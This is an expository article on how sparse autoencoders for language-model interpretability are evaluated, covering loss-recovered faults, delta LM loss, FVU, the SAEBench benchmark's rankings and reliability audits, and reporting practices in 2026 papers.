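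Researchers settled on a common way to report the comparison between April and July 2024, when three new designs came out and their developers had to show an advantage over earlier ones. All three papers measured sparsity with L0, but the first two measured fidelity differently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used loss recovered for Gated SAEs in April, while Gao and colleagues used normalized MSE and the rise in the language model's loss (delta LM loss) for TopK in June. In July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with both designs. They fixed the width, swept λ or K for each method, and plotted mean L0 against delta LM loss, with FVU as a second measure of fidelity. *Gemma Scope* used the same measures for its whole collection.

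### The faults of loss recovered

Rajamanoharan and colleagues described two faults of loss recovered in the paper on Gated SAEs. The more serious one is that the score depends on how much damage zeroing the site does. Gemma-7B has a normal loss of 2.5426. The last two columns of this table follow from the losses they published:

| Site in Gemma-7B | Loss after zeroing | Score if an SAE raises the loss by 0.17 | Rise in loss that scores 95% |
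|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 19.5891 | 99.0% | 0.852 |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 2.6881 | −17% | 0.007 |
| Attention output, layer 20 | 2.5726 | −467% | 0.0015 |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 26.1114 | 99.3% | 1.178 |

Knowing the type of site isn't enough to correct for these differences, because zeroing the MLP output does far more damage at layer 27 than at layer 20.

The other fault is that an SAE can score above 0% without decomposing anything. With no active latents, it still outputs its decoder bias, which usually harms the model less than the vector of zeros that defines 0%. Using the mean activation as the baseline would fix this, but the scores would still depend on the site.

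The group kept reporting loss recovered in that paper because changing the measure would only have relabeled the vertical axis of each plot. They also published the losses that readers need to convert the scores. In July they adopted delta LM loss, which needs no conversion.

Delta LM loss doesn't show which of two sites has the better SAE. In *Gemma Scope*, it was consistently higher on the residual stream than on MLP and attention outputs, while FVU was roughly the same at all three. The team's explanation is that one MLP or attention layer adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in its output is a small error for the layers that follow. FVU is therefore a useful second measure, since it gives the error relative to the activations at the same site.

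### Putting the loss on a more meaningful scale

A rise of 0.17 in loss is hard to judge on its own. Gao and colleagues converted it into pretraining compute, which gave the figure of 10% for their largest GPT-4 SAE. None of the later comparisons described below uses this measure, which requires a scaling law for the language model.

*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, suggested summarising a whole frontier in one number. It defines the "performance hit" as the rise in loss divided by the rise from replacing the activation with its mean, and plots this against s = 1/L0. The post then fits a Hill curve, a function from biology that starts at zero and levels off at 1:

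$$\text{hit} = \frac{s^n}{K^n + s^n}$$

K is the value of s at which the hit reaches one half, and n controls the curve's shape. If n is 1 and s is small, the curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/K, so we can compare two methods by the ratio of their slopes. By this measure, Gated SAEs were about 2.7 times better than plain ones on data taken from another source.

The single number depends on n being 1 for both methods. With n allowed to vary, the post's best fit on the residual stream had K = 1.04 and n = 1.01 for plain SAEs, and K = 6.28 and n = 0.816 for Gated SAEs. With these values, the plain SAE's hit is 2.6 times the Gated SAE's at an L0 of 10 but only 1.8 times at an L0 of 100. One factor can't describe a gap that changes with sparsity, and it would be even more misleading for curves that cross. A reader of the post preferred the ordinary frontier plot with logarithmic scales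 on both axes, which makes closely spaced curves easier to tell apart without assuming a formula.

### Choices that can change a ranking

Two groups can draw the same plot and still get different rankings, because the plot leaves many choices open.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the plain baseline a 50% larger dictionary, which offsets the extra arithmetic in each training step of a Gated SAE. But they noted that total training time usually grows by much less than 50%, because much of that time goes into generating activations or reading them from disk. Matching by training time would therefore have required a smaller increase in the baseline's dictionary size. When they gave both methods the same width on the one-layer model, the Gated SAE's lead was larger.

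The *Gemma Scope* team trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and SAEs with a million latents on 16 billion, four times as many. Under the rule Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, an SAE 64 times as wide needs about 12 times as many tokens to converge. The rule may not carry over to Gemma, and the narrow SAEs may have had more tokens than they needed, but comparisons across these widths could understate the benefit of a larger dictionary. Token budgets can also distort comparisons at a single width if some methods converge more slowly than others.

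**Special tokens.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues averaged their results without the extra tokens that mark the start and end of a text or fill empty space. Including such tokens can change the average a great deal in GPT-2 small, where the first token's activation has over 100 times the squared length of the others. If an SAE reconstructed that token perfectly but left 20% of the squared length unexplained on the 127 tokens after it, including the first token would lower the overall figure from 20% to about 11%.

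Most groups test SAEs on text held out from training, but the length of the test sequences varies. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 1,024. Tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, so tests on short sequences tend to give lower errors.

BatchTopK SAEs switch to selecting latents by a threshold at inference, so researchers have to plot them at their measured L0. Plotting the Gemma SAEs by Stępień and colleagues at their training k would hide BatchTopK's saving of about 5% in L0, which is most of its advantage over TopK.

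Gao and colleagues compared methods at the same L0 by interpolating between SAEs with straight lines on logarithmic axes. In a hypothetical case, one SAE has an MSE of 0.20 at an L0 of 100 and another has an MSE of 0.16 at an L0 of 200. Logarithmic interpolation gives an MSE of 0.185 at an L0 of 128, while linear interpolation gives 0.189. This 2% gap is as large as some published differences between methods.

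Choosing the nearest available SAE is simpler but less exact. For their human rating study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the SAEs with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. This is good enough for a rough comparison of interpretability but riskier for reconstruction, because FVU changes with L0. In experiments by Stępień and colleagues, TopK's FVU fell by about 17% each time L0 doubled. At that rate, a 10% mismatch in L0 changes FVU by nearly 3%, which is more than BatchTopK's improvement over TopK.

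Researchers can also adjust the penalty during training. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that does this for L1-trained and JumpReLU SAEs until they reach a target L0. They also used five random seeds at each L0, which shows how much of a gap is due to chance.

### SAEBench

SAEBench settled many of these choices by training all the competing SAEs in one project. Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version on 10 December 2024 and version 1.0, which has over 200 SAEs, in March 2025. Version 1.0 covers seven kinds of SAE: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and p-anneal. A p-anneal SAE starts training with an L1 penalty, which gradually changes to be closer to L0.

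Karvonen and colleagues trained each kind of SAE at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They used one layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma 2 2B. They trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate, batch size and warm-up. By contrast, SAEs in the Gemma Scope project could receive their data in different orders.

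Training every SAE with the same settings probably leaves the widest ones further from their best performance, because wider SAEs need more tokens and lower learning rates. Every SAE was also trained on the same number of tokens, so Matryoshka SAEs and wide dictionaries used more compute than the others.

SAEBench includes eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the language model predicts text from reconstructions |
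| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict where it fires |
| Sparse probing | whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept |
| Feature absorption | whether specific latents stop a general one from firing |
| RAVEL | whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else |
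| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether switching off latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether switching off one concept's latents affects only that concept's classifier |

In RAVEL, a successful change makes the model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. Evaluating one SAE takes about 65 minutes on a consumer GPU, after a shared setup of under two hours.

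For the frontier plot, the project went back to loss recovered with a zero baseline. The choice of baseline does not affect its rankings because the project compares SAEs only at the same site. The tests leave out special tokens because Gemma Scope and some other public SAEs were not trained on them. They run on 128-token sequences from OpenWebText, while the SAEs were trained on 1,024-token sequences from the Pile. The scores therefore also depend on how well an SAE works on text from a different source.

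### The frontier and the other rankings

On Gemma 2 2B, at a width of about 65,000 and an L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues ranked the architectures on the frontier from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal, ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, only p-anneal and ReLU were still clearly worse than the others.

The ranking confirms most of the gains that earlier papers had reported separately. The exception is that TopK outperformed JumpReLU here, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found JumpReLU equal or slightly better on Gemma 2 9B. They had used 16 times as many training tokens, SAEs twice as wide, and a larger language model. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so it is still uncertain which method is better.

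Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on the frontier but, at an L0 between 40 and 200, led on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The project's web page describes them only as near best on sparse probing.

Matryoshka SAEs' lead was clearest at the largest width and shrank or disappeared in smaller dictionaries. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every other kind of SAE but only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than the others. Their advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

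SAE rankings on the frontier also differed from those on the rest of the benchmark. P-anneal had less absorption than Gated but worse loss recovered. The plain ReLU SAE, which was last on the frontier, scored best at recognising a concept from one latent, though only at an L0 above 200. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the frontier is necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. They declined to combine the eight scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary.

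A poorly trained baseline can make a weak method look good, as happened in the beta version of SAEBench. Its ReLU SAEs, trained with the 2023 recipe, seemed to have less absorption than the newer kinds, but they had the most when the SAEBench team retrained them with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. The team believes the first result came from a large share of dead latents, a training fault that the frontier plot alone would not have revealed.

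### How reliable the other metrics are

By 2026, SAEBench was the usual way to evaluate SAEs, so its errors mattered. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of the benchmark's metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

In one test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE and changed only the random seed. The table shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

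| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probing with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Standard sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the average score. The probing test with 113 datasets, which SAEBench added after publication, is much more precise than the original version with five.

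More seriously, SCR and TPP scores could fall as an SAE trained. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated them during training. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell over time, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With only 10 latents switched off, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. On synthetic data with known features, SCR with many latents gave lower scores to better SAEs. Chanin advises against using either metric.

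These are two of the five evaluations on which Matryoshka SAEs led, and Bussmann and colleagues used both in their original paper. The case for Matryoshka now depends more on absorption, RAVEL and probing. The audit did not cover absorption, which tests for one specific failure, but Matryoshka SAEs led by a very large margin there. They also recovered known features best in SynthSAEBench, so the overall finding probably still holds.

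Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores could detect the small differences between the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. MSE separated the SAEs most clearly and consistently.

This gives researchers a practical reason to keep using the frontier, but an SAE with a largely random dictionary can still score well on precise measures of fidelity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. These SAEs matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy loss and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them. ReLU SAEs are the weakest on the frontier, so the result doesn't show that a largely random dictionary could match a newer method.

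### Practice in 2026

Papers from 2026 usually report L0 and some measure of reconstruction on held-out text, but they differ in the details. The Qwen3 collection in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* follows the Gemma Scope form most closely. The paper reports delta LM loss and variance explained (1 minus FVU) at fixed widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. It sets aside a billion tokens for evaluation and uses sequences of 1,024 tokens.

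Their frontier plot is less informative than the one it was modeled on. It includes only two target L0 values per width, 80 and 160, so each curve is a line between two points. The horizontal axis shows target rather than measured L0, and each point is an average over all layers. Variance explained hardly changed between the two targets, although doubling L0 usually brings a visible gain. If the sparsity penalty didn't produce the target L0 values, the true values could be closer together than they appear in the plot.

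The same site name can refer to different activations. The Qwen3 SAEs reconstruct the attention output after the attention layer's last matrix, while the *Gemma Scope* SAEs reconstruct it before that matrix. Attention SAEs tended to harm the model's predictions most in Qwen3-1.7B, whereas residual stream SAEs did in Gemma 2.

In July, Deshpande (2026) published a much stricter comparison in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*. The new SAEs had an extra loss term so that linear classifiers and regressions fitted to their reconstructions would give the same predictions as those fitted to the original activations. Deshpande paired each new SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE that had the same starting weights and token order. The weight of the new term was chosen in short runs on separate data and fixed before three pairs were trained on 100 million tokens each.

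All the SAEs were trained with k = 32. The measured L0 was 31.0 to 31.3 for the ordinary SAEs and 30.5 to 30.8 for the new ones, so the new SAEs did not benefit from using more active latents. Their normalized MSE was also slightly lower. With L0 and MSE nearly matched, the new term reduced the distortion of the linear predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%.

Deshpande also proved that equal MSE and equal L0 do not determine this kind of fidelity. In a two-dimensional example, two reconstructions use one latent per input and have the same squared error of 0.25, but one preserves the first of two target quantities exactly and distorts the second, while the other does the reverse. Two SAEs at the same point on a frontier plot can therefore lose different information.

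*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, also from July, still reports loss recovered with zeros as the baseline. Its other fidelity measure is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. This can't be read as an FVU because it is neither squared nor measured against the mean. A value of 0.3, for example, means that the error has 9% of the activation's squared length. The paper's test set has 5,000 tokens, compared with about 2 million in the 2024 JumpReLU paper.

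Some comparisons match L0 but do not trace a curve. nickypro's *SONAR SAEs* provides the SAEs for a paper submitted to a 2026 conference, which compares JumpReLU, BatchTopK and two versions of Gated on sentence embeddings. All have 16,384 latents, and the researchers tuned each to a similar measured L0. The comparison is fair at that level of sparsity, but the ranking could differ at another.
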